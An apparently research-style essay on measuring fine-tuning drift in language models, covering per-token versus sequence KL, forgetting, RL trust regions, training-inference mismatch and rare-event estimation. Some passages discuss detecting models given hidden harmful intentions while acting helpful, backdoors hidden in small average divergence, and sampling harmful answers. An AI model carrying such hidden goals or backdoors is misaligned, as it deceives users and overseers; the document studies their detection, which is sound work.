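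In one example, a puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens changed rank after reinforcement learning and 390 after supervised fine-tuning. These counts also depend on the length of each answer, so a per-token rate would give a fairer comparison.

Ranks can also mislead. Two words trade places if their probabilities go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, even though the prediction has barely changed. If the top word goes from 40% to 99%, its log-probability rises by 0.9 nats but its rank stays the same. A rank-based measure would count about 30% of the top choices at Meng and colleagues' high-divergence positions as unchanged.

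### Does the drift predict forgetting?

A measure of drift is more useful if it predicts something else about the model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that drift predicts forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on a new task. They measured drift from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned, so B here means that checkpoint. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks.

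At the same performance on the new task, the reinforcement learning versions had forgotten less. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(B ‖ F) on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was tighter in a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions could solve the task perfectly. KL(B ‖ F) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, KL(F ‖ B) explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. When the researchers calculated the fully correct distribution closest to the original model and used it for supervised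 fine-tuning, the classifier forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the final distribution than on the training method.

The KL in *RL's Razor* is by definition a sum over tokens. Its formulas assign probabilities to complete responses, and by the chain rule, the divergence between two such distributions is the sum of token terms. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also splits the paper's sequence KL this way. However, Shenfeld and colleagues don't specify whether their estimates for language models were sums or per-token averages. The classifier results don't resolve this, because the classifier outputs a single label, for which the sum and the average are identical.

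For comparisons within one task, it makes little difference whether one uses a per-token measure or a sum. KL(B ‖ F) averages over responses that the original model writes, so their average length is the same for every fine-tuned model. Dividing the sum by that length shrinks every value by the same factor and leaves the fit unchanged. The 71% is therefore not evidence for either measure over the other. The choice would matter when comparing a short tool call with a long mathematical solution. It would also matter for KL(F ‖ B), because the fine-tuned model then determines the length of the responses.

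Later results make the law look less general. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning led to less drift and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL(B ‖ F) and forgetting was only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

If drift on the new task causes forgetting, penalizing drift should reduce it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic news articles. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 37% to 24% on a hard mathematics test without a penalty, but only to 36% with a KL penalty. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 50% to 24% without the penalty and to 28% with it. This is only a partial test, since the same penalty weight can allow different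 amounts of drift in different models.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the new task is the wrong place to measure. They trained vision-language models on five reasoning tasks in succession and found severe forgetting even with reinforcement learning. In their analysis, what matters is the divergence on the old task, averaged over responses from the old model. They prove this limit:

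loss in average reward ≤ R × √(½ × H × mean per-token KL)

R is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum response length. The sequence KL is H times the mean per-token KL, so any performance guarantee based on the per-token rate also depends on length. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the limit is informative only when it is below 1, which requires a sequence KL below 2 nats. At 0.01 nats per token, responses must be shorter than 200 tokens to meet that requirement.

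### What a few large changes add up to

From the cross-sampling results, we can roughly estimate how improbable a text becomes under the base model when only a few tokens change. The SimpleRL experiment on AIME 2024 replaced about 38 tokens in answers of roughly 1,000 tokens. If the trained model gives each of those 38 tokens 2.7 to 7.4 times the base model's probability (1 to 2 nats), and the models agree everywhere else, the log-likelihood ratio of the text is 38 to 76 nats. The base model is then between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 10³³ times less likely than the trained model to write the text.

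The average is only 0.04 to 0.08 nats per token, and 96% of the predictions haven't changed. Even when few predictions change, the whole sequence can be improbable under the base model. Assuming the same 1 to 2 nats for each of the 280 tokens in the DAPO experiment gives a total of 280 to 560 nats over about 3,600 tokens.

The 1 to 2 nats are only an illustration, but the measurements by Huan and colleagues suggest a similar scale. If their 0.084 for reinforcement learning is a mean per token in nats, the total over a 1,000-token answer would be 84 nats.

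Positions with a divergence near zero may contribute too. In the earlier two-word example, with 57% against 50%, the JS divergence is only 0.0025 per token, below the 0.01 that Meng and colleagues used as the cutoff for low divergence when they compared types of tokens. Two models that differed as in this example at each of 10,000 positions would have no high-divergence positions, but their sequence KL would be 98 nats. The JS divergence also understates very large changes. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to nearly one adds almost 14 nats to the log-likelihood ratio, but the JS divergence at that position can't exceed 0.69.

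A theorem in the same study covers a mixture in which the trained version picks the token wherever the per-token KL exceeds a threshold, and the base model picks the rest. The sequence KL between this mixture and the trained version is at most the threshold times the number of tokens the base model picks. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 900 such tokens, the limit is 27 nats, though the researchers expect the real value to be much lower. Accuracy recovered anyway, so the remaining small differences seem to matter little for solving AIME problems, whatever their effect on the probability of the text.

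Accuracy can improve with very little drift. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, the closest to the original model is the one that keeps the model's own correct answers in their original proportions. Its KL from the original model is −log p, where p is the original success rate, so for a success rate of 8% it is 2.5 nats, regardless of answer length. *Denser ≠ Better* gives a formula for partial improvement, by which going from 8% to 25% would require only 0.13 nats if all problems were equally hard.

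If the estimate of 38 to 76 nats is roughly right, most of the drift in the SimpleRL version was not strictly necessary for the higher accuracy. Some of it may be changes in style that the reward didn't require, and some may come from problems the base model almost never solves, for which the minimum is higher. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning finds the closest successful distribution, but only under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

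### What "accessible to the base model" means

Meng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning steers the model toward better lines of reasoning that were already "accessible" to the base model. Their experiments support part of this. After a limited number of substitutions, the base model finished the answers alone and got more of them right, so it could do much of the reasoning once the text was following a good line. Most of the substituted tokens were also plausible continuations under the base model's own predictions.

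It is harder to say that the base model could have found the path alone, because the trained version runs alongside it at every step of cross-sampling. Comparing the two determines where to intervene, and the trained version then picks the token. Without a limit on interventions, the mixture follows the trained version wherever the two clearly disagree, so it performs like the trained version, as expected.

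Having every token in the base model's top three is also only weak evidence that the base model would produce the same response as the trained version. Three options at each of 38 positions make about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations, so a model that chose among them at random would almost never pick the same 38 tokens. Some of the options may also be unavailable in practice. The experiments sampled at top-p 0.7, so if the base model gives its first choice a probability of 75%, it never picks its second or third.

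The base model succeeded in 8% of its AIME 2024 attempts without help, and it may be able to solve more of the problems, since many different texts can lead to the same correct answer. Pass@k would test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. Neither the number of changed tokens nor the probability of one particular solution measures how many problems the model could solve that way.

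## The case for whole-sequence measures: users and rewards meet complete outputs

Someone who asks a model for a proof reads the whole proof, and a program that grades it gives one reward for the complete answer. A per-token measure describes how fine-tuning changes the next-token distribution after a given prefix, but neither the reader nor the grading program receives that distribution. The measure also treats the prefix as fixed, although fine-tuning changes which prefixes the model writes.

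Suppose a base model starts 90% of its geometry proofs with coordinates and the rest with an extra line in the diagram, and fine-tuning reverses these shares. After the opening, the two models assign the same probabilities to every token. The sequence KL divergence is 1.76 nats, all from a single position, however long the proofs are. Over a 2,000-token proof, that averages out to 0.0009 nats per token. This average is close to zero even though the share of users who get a proof by coordinates has dropped from 90% to 10%.

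### The log ratio as evidence of authorship

Suppose a text came from either the base model or the fine-tuned model, and someone wants to know which. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the best test is to compute the text's log-likelihood ratio and attribute the text to the fine-tuned model if the ratio is above some threshold. No other test with the same false positive rate correctly identifies more of the fine-tuned model's texts.

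The evidence about which model wrote an output is the sum of the log-probability differences over its tokens, so the per-token average has to be multiplied by the length. If both models were equally likely to be the author beforehand, an average of 0.01 nats per token gives odds of 2.7 to 1 after 100 tokens and 22,000 to 1 after 1,000.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used summed log ratios to detect hidden instructions. A fine-tuned Olmo 3 model received one of two system prompts, saying either that it loved owls or that it loved trains, and then continued sequences of numbers. Amram scored each sequence twice with the base model, once after a description of an owl-loving assistant and once after a description of a train-loving one. The difference between the two log-probabilities is a log-likelihood ratio, but it compares one model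 in two contexts rather than a base model with a fine-tuned one.

A single sequence was weak evidence of which prompt produced it. The AUC, the chance that a random sequence from the owl prompt scores higher than a random one from the train prompt, was 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. Summing the ratios of 30 sequences raised it to 0.96. That is close to the 0.95 expected if the ratios are independent and roughly normal, with the same spread for both prompts, because summing 30 of them then widens the gap between the prompts by a factor of √30 relative to the spread. GPT-4.1's AUC was only 0.68 when Amram showed it the two prompts and asked which one had produced the sequences.

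The test is optimal only if it uses the probabilities from which the sequences were sampled. The base model's probabilities are a substitute, and they did worse on some comparisons. Even given 30 sequences, the base model reached an AUC of only 0.70 at distinguishing number sequences written with the owl prompt from those written with no special prompt. The model that wrote the sequences, scoring them with the real prompts, did best on both number tasks.

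Two models may also behave the same in every way that matters to a user, even when there is strong evidence about which one wrote a set of answers. In another experiment, the hidden prompt described a secret desire to harm the user but told the model to act helpful, harmless and honest. Amram removed every answer that looked harmful or unusual. The ratio summed over 30 of the remaining answers still distinguished this model from one without the prompt, with an AUC of 0.94. Yet the model with the prompt took opportunities to do harm no more often than the other.

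### Why the classical error bound grows with the square of the length

Reinforcement learning provides a second argument for whole-sequence measures. In each round, one version of the model, called the rollout policy, writes a batch of texts. The program then adjusts another version, the training policy, to earn more reward. Sampling new texts after every small adjustment would be slow, so the program uses the old texts to estimate the gain in reward.

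Write ρₜ for the training policy's probability of token t divided by the rollout policy's, and R(y) for the reward. The exact gain in average reward depends on the product of the ratios:

gain = average over y from the rollout policy of [ R(y) × (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T − 1) ]

Training programs usually replace it with a surrogate that adds up the changes at single tokens:

surrogate = average over y from the rollout policy of [ R(y) × ((ρ₁ − 1) + (ρ₂ − 1) + … + (ρ_T − 1)) ]

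If every ratio in a text is 1.01, the two brackets nearly agree at 10 tokens, where the product gives 0.105 and the sum gives 0.10. At 1,000 tokens, the product gives about 21,000 and the sum gives 10. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an exact formula for the error in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The error at each position is the change at that token, ρₜ − 1, times one minus the product of all later ratios. The surrogate is inaccurate because it ignores how the probability of the rest of the text has changed.

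A trust region is a limit on how far the two policies may differ, meant to keep this error small. In their work on Trust Region Masking, Li and colleagues show how little the classical limit guarantees for long texts. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A KL divergence of 0.0001 nats at one token allows a total variation distance of at most 0.0071 there. In the classical argument, the distribution of prefixes can shift by that much again with every token. The error at each position is proportional to the shift so far, and adding up shifts that grow steadily over T positions gives a total that grows as T²:

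|error| ≤ T × (T − 1) × largest per-token KL

With 4,096 tokens and at most 0.0001 nats per token, the bound is 1,677, which is too large to be useful because the reward is at most 1. The bound is this large partly because it assumes that the shift in prefixes, measured as a total variation distance, reaches 29 by the last token, although that distance can never exceed 1.

Li and colleagues derive several tighter bounds:

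| How the bound limits the shift in prefixes | Growth with length | Bound at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount added at every token (classical) | T² | 1,677 |
| The same, but capped at 1 | T | 114 |
| From the KL divergence between prefixes | T^1.5 | 35 |
| From a sequence KL of 0.01 nats | T | 8.2 |
| From total variation distances of 0.005 per token and 0.05 per sequence | T | 4.1 |

The third row uses the chain rule. The KL divergence between two distributions of prefixes grows at most in proportion to the number of tokens, and the total variation distance grows at most as the square root of the KL. After 100 tokens, the prefixes can therefore have shifted by at most 10 times the limit for one token, rather than 100 times. The bound in the fourth row helps only when drift is rare. With 0.0001 nats at each of the 4,096 tokens, the sequence KL would be 0.41 nats instead of 0.01,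 and the bound would be 52, which is worse than the third row's bound.

Li and colleagues call the resulting guarantee non-vacuous, but the surrogate would have to predict a gain above 4.1 to ensure any improvement, and neither the reward nor a real gain can exceed 1. At 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound stays below 1 for texts of up to 100 tokens. The bound in the third row stays below 1 up to about 380 tokens, which is real progress but still far short of the length of a long reasoning trace.

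### The average and the maximum

All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token. Li and colleagues use the earlier example of two models that disagree only after one rare prefix to prove that no formula can bound this maximum from a sequence KL. Their method therefore discards a whole text from the update if the per-token KL exceeds a threshold anywhere in it. Dropping only the tokens above the threshold would leave the divergence between the two policies unchanged.

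The method doesn't fully provide the guarantee either. The guarantee requires the KL to stay below the threshold after every prefix the rollout policy could generate, and if that were true, there would be nothing to discard. The method is also more likely to discard longer texts. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold at random, it discards 1% of texts with 100 tokens and 63% of texts with 10,000.

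When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, limiting either the maximum divergence at any token to 0.05 nats or the average to 0.001 nats per token kept training stable. Limits twice as loose failed separately but worked together, so in practice the maximum and the average seem to detect different problems.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't use the maximum at all:

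|error| ≤ 4 × largest reward × expected sum over t of the total variation distance at token t

They call this the average-divergence form, but it averages only over texts and sums over the positions within each text. It is compatible with Li and colleagues' proof that an average can't limit the maximum, because that proof doesn't show that a guarantee needs the maximum. For 4,096 tokens with a distance of 0.005 at each, the new bound is 82, compared with 839 for the form that uses the maximum. If only one token in 25 differs by that much and the others don't differ, the new bound falls to 3.3, while the form with the maximum stays at 839. The new bound therefore suits the sparse changes that reinforcement learning tends to produce.

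A few large changes can still ruin a training run. PPO, the most widely used algorithm, limits the probability ratio of the sampled token, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, so PPO blocks further increases. Lowering a probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO allows. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.004 nats in the first case and 0.43 in the second. Qi, Zhou and colleagues started with a training method that reliably collapsed. They blocked only the updates on poorly rewarded answers where the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, and blocking them was enough to keep training stable.

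Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also account for where in the text a change occurs. Their error bound weights the divergence at token t in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a change at token 100 counts about 42 times as much as the same change at token 4,000, and the first 29% of positions carry half of the weight. Their training method sets stricter limits on early tokens and also limits the weighted average divergence over every prefix, so a text that has already drifted has less room to drift further. If the limit on that average is half the limit for a single token, the error bound halves too. In their tests on recent AIME problems, this method had the highest average scores at every model size.

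This is a worst-case weighting for the surrogate's error and doesn't imply that a KL divergence should count early tokens more heavily. The sequence KL takes its prefixes from the changed model, so it already includes the effect of an early change on the rest of the text, which the surrogate leaves out.

All these studies compare a rollout policy with a training policy, usually a few updates apart, rather than a base model with a fine-tuned one. The chain rule, the limit on how far prefixes can shift, and the proof about averages and maxima hold for any two models that generate text token by token. The guarantees of improvement apply to a training step and have no counterpart for a finished model. The bounds on prefix shift also stop being informative at a sequence KL of 2 nats, like the earlier limit on forgetting.

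### Identical weights in two programs

A rollout policy and a training policy can differ even when they have the same weights. Most laboratories generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Two programs rarely add in the same order. Even one program may change the order depending on how many requests it processes together, so a model's probabilities can depend on how busy the server is.

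These rounding differences provide a reference point for drift, because they show how large a sequence KL can get when nobody has changed the model. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated about 20 million tokens on 2,048 mathematics problems with one program and computed their probabilities again with another. This is close to 10,000 tokens per problem. At that length, their per-token values add up as follows:

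| Model | Per-token KL (nats) | Sum over 10,000 tokens (nats) | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00064 | 6.4 | 600 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.001535 | 15.4 | 4.6 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same experts in both programs | 0.00075 | 7.5 | 1,800 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. When two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. Ma and colleagues found that when two programs ran the model, 94% of tokens went through a different expert in at least one layer. Reusing the first program's expert choices in the second halved the divergence between the two.

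More precise numbers also help. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, has steps eight times as coarse as those of the older FP16. For Qwen3-4B, *Relax* (2026) reports an average absolute difference in log-probability of 0.0122 nats per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. These averages are not KL divergences, since differences in opposite directions don't cancel. If the errors are normally distributed, the sequence KL over 10,000 tokens is about 1.2 nats in BF16 and 0.02 in FP16. A few large errors would raise both figures. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the log ratios of whole responses and found that the mismatch grew with length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes programs that add numbers in the same order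 everywhere, which brought the KL divergence to exactly zero.

A sequence KL of about 6 nats between a base model and a fine-tuned model over 10,000 tokens is no larger than the difference between two programs running the same 8-billion-parameter model. The same program should compute both models' probabilities to keep rounding differences out of the result. If a different program generated the text, the average log ratio will still be too low by the KL divergence between the two programs, which is 6.4 nats for Qwen3-8B.

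Such small differences can have large effects on training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares a standard setup with one whose two programs agree to the last bit. The reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the standard setup, but kept rising and reached 0.753 with exact agreement.

In a run with a smaller model, the reward dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40 while the average KL hardly moved. The paper concludes that average KL estimates are not enough to detect the problem. But that KL compared two versions of the model inside the training program, so it left out the difference between that program and the one that had written the text. When the comparison used the probabilities from the program that had written the text, the average KL did rise. This weakens the run as evidence against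 averages, because the result depended on which distributions were compared.

Attempts to correct the mismatch test more directly whether training needs whole-sequence ratios. Weighting each token's update by that token's probability ratio corrects only the choice of the next token and leaves the distribution of prefixes unchanged, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Weighting by the ratio of the whole text corrects both. Qi, Liu and colleagues tried both methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve some of the time. Training with token ratios collapsed after reaching 82% or 88% accuracy, depending on the software. Training with whole-text ratios stayed stable and reached 95%, but it was slow because the ratio of a long text varies so much. Using FP16 in both programs brought accuracy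 to 99%.

However, Qi, Zhou and colleagues reached nearly perfect rewards on the same problems without whole-text ratios. They limited the divergence at each token instead, which worked as long as they measured it from the program that had written the text.

The size of the sum doesn't determine how much harm it does, either. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles. When an 8-bit version of the model wrote the texts, rounding contributed about 0.02 nats per token and a steady 8.9 nats over long responses. With a correction that subtracts the average effect of the mismatch at each prefix, the model still reached 46.5% accuracy, the same as without the 8-bit version. In another run with the same correction, an outdated copy of the model wrote the texts, and the gap grew by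 about 0.7 nats with every training step. Training began to go off course around step 12, when the gap reached the same size as in the 8-bit run, and the model ended at 12.2% accuracy. The rounding error stays the same whatever the model learns, but the gap from outdated weights comes from learning and biases the next update, which widens the gap further.

### Selection has a fixed price

How the sum grows with length can also rule out some explanations of what fine-tuning did. Suppose that fine-tuning only made the base model keep to texts with a certain property, and that a fraction q of the base model's texts have it. The fine-tuned model then gives each of these texts 1/q times its original probability and never writes any others. Every text it writes has a log-likelihood ratio of exactly ln(1/q), so this is also the sequence KL:

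KL(F ‖ B) = ln(1/q)

If 1% of the base model's texts have the property, the sequence KL is 4.6 nats, whatever the length of the texts. If one text in a million has it, the sequence KL is 13.8 nats. The same formula gives the minimum of 2.5 nats for a model that starts with a success rate of 8%. The per-token average would shrink as texts got longer, even though fine-tuning made the same selection.

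The formula gives a constant only if q stays the same as texts get longer. q could plausibly stay the same for a property such as ending with the correct answer, but it shrinks with length for a rule that applies to every sentence. If each of the base model's sentences has a 90% chance of avoiding the word "but", independently of the others, the formula gives 10.5 nats for avoiding it throughout 100 sentences and 105 nats for 1,000.

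A similar limit applies to mixtures. Suppose the base model's distribution over complete texts is a mixture, with a share w of its texts coming from a component C and the rest from elsewhere. C might be the way a careful mathematician writes. If fine-tuning makes the model write only like C, then no text can have a ratio above 1/w, because the base model gives every text at least w times the probability that C gives it. Therefore:

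KL(F ‖ B) ≤ ln(1/w)

For a component behind one text in a thousand, the limit is 6.9 nats, even if the "text" is everything the model ever writes. The divergence stops growing because the base model also conditions on the prefix. As the text looks more like the mathematician's, the base model gives more weight to C when it predicts the next token. Once that weight has risen from 0.001 to 0.13, the log-likelihood ratio has reached 4.9 nats, and the rest of the text can add at most 2.0 more.

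If the sequence KL is 100 nats, any component that fine-tuning could have selected had a share of at most e⁻¹⁰⁰ in the base model. If the sequence KL keeps growing in proportion to length, no component with a fixed share can explain the change. This constrains the idea that fine-tuning merely selects a persona the base model already had.

But steady growth can have a trivial cause. A slight preference for one of two synonyms, as in the earlier two-word example, adds 98 nats over 10,000 choices. If fine-tuning selected the one-in-a-thousand mathematician and also added this preference, the total would be about 105 nats, of which selection accounts for at most 6.9. A plot of the running total would rise quickly at first and then at a steady rate. The steady part would look the same if the fine-tuned model had acquired a new skill instead of a preference between synonyms.

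## The case for measuring how often a behavior occurs

The per-token KL and the sequence KL both treat differently worded texts as different outcomes, so neither can distinguish a new skill from a preference between synonyms. A third way to measure drift starts by grouping texts that show the same behavior. For example, a refusal that opens with "I'm sorry" and one that opens with "Unfortunately" belong in the same group because neither helps the user.

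In this view, a behavior is a set S of complete outputs. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, define its probability as a sum over the set:

B(S) = sum over y in S of B(y)

Each term can be tiny while the sum is large, because there may be an enormous number of terms.

### Ten million ways to refuse

Suppose a refusal consists of an apology, a statement that the model can't help, a reason, and an offer of something else. With 20 possible apologies, 50 statements, 100 reasons and 100 offers, there are 10 million different refusals. If a base model refuses a certain request 5% of the time and uses all of these refusals equally often, each refusal has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹. In a million samples, the base model would refuse about 50,000 times but would almost certainly never write a particular refusal chosen in advance.

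Now suppose that the fine-tuned model always refuses this request in the same words. The log-likelihood ratio of that text is 19.1 nats, so the fine-tuned model is about 200 million times as likely as the base model to produce it. Only 3.0 of these nats come from refusing 20 times as often. The other 16.1 come from always using one wording out of 10 million, a change most users would never notice.

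The same split works for any behavior. Write p for the fine-tuned model's probability of showing it and b for the base model's. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the sequence KL into three parts:

KL(F ‖ B) = kl(p, b) + p × (KL within S) + (1 − p) × (KL outside S)

where kl(p, b) = p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

The first part is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whether an output shows the behavior. The second compares how the models spread their probability over the texts that show it, and the third does the same for all other texts. In the refusal example, the parts are 3.0, 16.1 and 0 nats. If the fine-tuned model still refused only 5% of the time but always in the same words, and nothing else changed, the sequence KL would be 0.8 nats even though the refusal rate was unchanged.

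### A lower limit on the base probability

The second and third parts can't be negative, so kl(p, b) is at most the sequence KL. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gives in its general form. Whatever one computes from the data, the distributions of the results are at most as far apart as the two original distributions. Here the computation reduces a whole text to a yes or no.

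This gives a lower limit on how often the base model must have shown the behavior. Write K for the sequence KL. Expanding the logarithms in kl(p, b) ≤ K gives:

p ln(1/b) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − b)) − h(p) ≤ K

Here h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the binary entropy, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and never more than ln 2, or about 0.69. The second term on the left is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Solving for b:

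b ≥ exp(−(K + h(p))/p)

If a fine-tuned model always shows the behavior and its sequence KL is 10 nats, then p is 1, h(p) is 0, and b is at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045. The base model must therefore have shown the behavior at least once in about 22,000 outputs on average. Its rate was exactly e⁻¹⁰ if fine-tuning only removed the outputs without the behavior and left the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

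If the sequence KL is 500 nats and p is still 1, the lower limit on the base model's rate is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, which no experiment could distinguish from zero. The behavior could be new, or the base model could already have shown it every time, because a slight preference between synonyms can add 500 nats over a long enough text. A large KL is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning created a behavior.

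In the third case, which is more worrying, the sequence KL is only 0.01 nats and the fine-tuned model shows the behavior in one output out of 1,000. Then h(p) is 0.0079 and the lower limit on the base model's rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, so fine-tuning could have made the behavior about 60,000 times as common. At that limit, with a million outputs a day, the base model would show the behavior about once in two months and the fine-tuned model would show it 1,000 times a day.

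The KL stays small because it is an average over all outputs. Each output that shows the behavior has a log-likelihood ratio of about 11 nats, but only one output in 1,000 shows it, so together they contribute 0.011 nats. The other outputs become slightly less probable, which subtracts 0.001 nats and leaves a total of about 0.01. If the outputs are 1,000 tokens long, the average is 0.00001 nats per token, far smaller than the rounding differences between two programs running the same model.

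(Gerchinovitz and colleagues use ln 2 in place of h(p), which makes for a simpler formula. It costs only a factor of two in the first case, but in the third it lowers the limit to less than 10⁻³⁰⁵.)

Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the inequality also holds when K, p and b are averages over many prompts. A small average can also hide a large change in behavior on a few prompts. Suppose the sequence KL averages 0.01 nats over 1,000 prompts. All of it could come from one prompt with a KL of 10 nats, on which a behavior's probability rose from 0.000045 to 1, while nothing changed on the other 999. A backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off, could produce this pattern.

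### Counting, and the 3/N rule

KL leaves a wide range for b, the behavior's probability under the base model. The obvious alternative is to sample the base model and count how often the behavior occurs. With N samples, the relative standard error of the count is about 1/√(Nb), so an error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences. If the behavior has a probability of 10⁻⁹, that means about 10¹¹ samples.

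Often there are no hits. The chance of this in N independent samples is (1 − b)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᶜ when the expected number of hits is c. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* also uses this limit. With three expected hits, the chance of seeing none is about 5%, so after N samples without a hit, the upper bound on b at 95% confidence is about 3/N. For ten thousand samples, that bound is 0.0003. Lowering it to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, the probability in the third case, would take about 180 million samples without a hit.

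Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a handful of samples can give a very misleading picture. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, none of which was a base model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The share rose from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

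### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples by drawing them from another model, the proposal Q, which shows the behavior more often. Each hit then counts only in proportion to how probable it was under the base model:

estimate of b = average over y drawn from Q of [ B(y)/Q(y) if y shows the behavior, otherwise 0 ]

The average is correct as long as Q can write every text in S that the base model can. But the weight B(y)/Q(y) is a likelihood ratio, so it multiplies over the tokens of a text. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size rule for rare events, the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the KL divergence from Q of the base model's instances of the behavior. If Q is the base model itself, this comes to 1/b, the average number of samples needed to see the behavior once. If Q always shows the behavior but its wording differs from the base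 model's instances by 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, it comes to e¹⁰⁰. Sampling directly from the base model would take fewer samples for almost any behavior worth asking about.

A bad proposal can be hard to detect from its samples. Suppose we use the fine-tuned model from the refusal example as the proposal to estimate how often the base model refuses. It writes one particular refusal in all but one in a million outputs, and the rest are drawn from the other 9,999,999 refusals. A thousand samples will almost certainly all be the common refusal, each with a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁹. The estimate is then 5 × 10⁻⁹ with no scatter, while the true value is 5%. Almost all of the true value comes from the other refusals, which together appear about once in a million samples and have a weight of 50,000 each.

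Angell and colleagues make their proposals by steering. They take the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on safe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. They control the weights in two ways. They either blend the steered model's next-token distribution with the original's, or have the steered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. In the second case, every ratio after the handover is 1, so the weight stops changing however long the answer gets.

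The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting to reach the same estimates, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The comparison used counts from 10,000 direct samples, which can't confirm probabilities much below 10⁻⁴, so the method's estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹² deserve much less trust.

### Iterative Unalignment

Steering requires examples of the behavior, and for a very rare behavior there may be none. In September 2026, Yang, Mittal and colleagues published Iterative Unalignment, a method that doesn't require them. It is a statistical method for building a proposal, and its final output is a probability. Despite its name, it is not an attack on safety training.

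The program copies the model and trains the copy for 300 rounds. In each round, the copy generates 128 texts, and the program gives each text a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in the text, the score is that token's average log-probability over all positions, which provides a training signal even when the token never appears. The program then subtracts the Rao–Blackwellized estimate of the sequence KL as a penalty for drifting from the original model. It strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too unequal and relaxes it when they are more even than necessary. After the last round, it freezes the copy, draws new texts and averages their weights.

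The penalty matters because the estimate's variance has two sources. The proposal may rarely produce the event, or it may produce it often but in the wrong proportions, like the fine-tuned model that overuses one refusal. With too little penalty, the copy produced the event in only a few easy ways, and the estimates were far too low.

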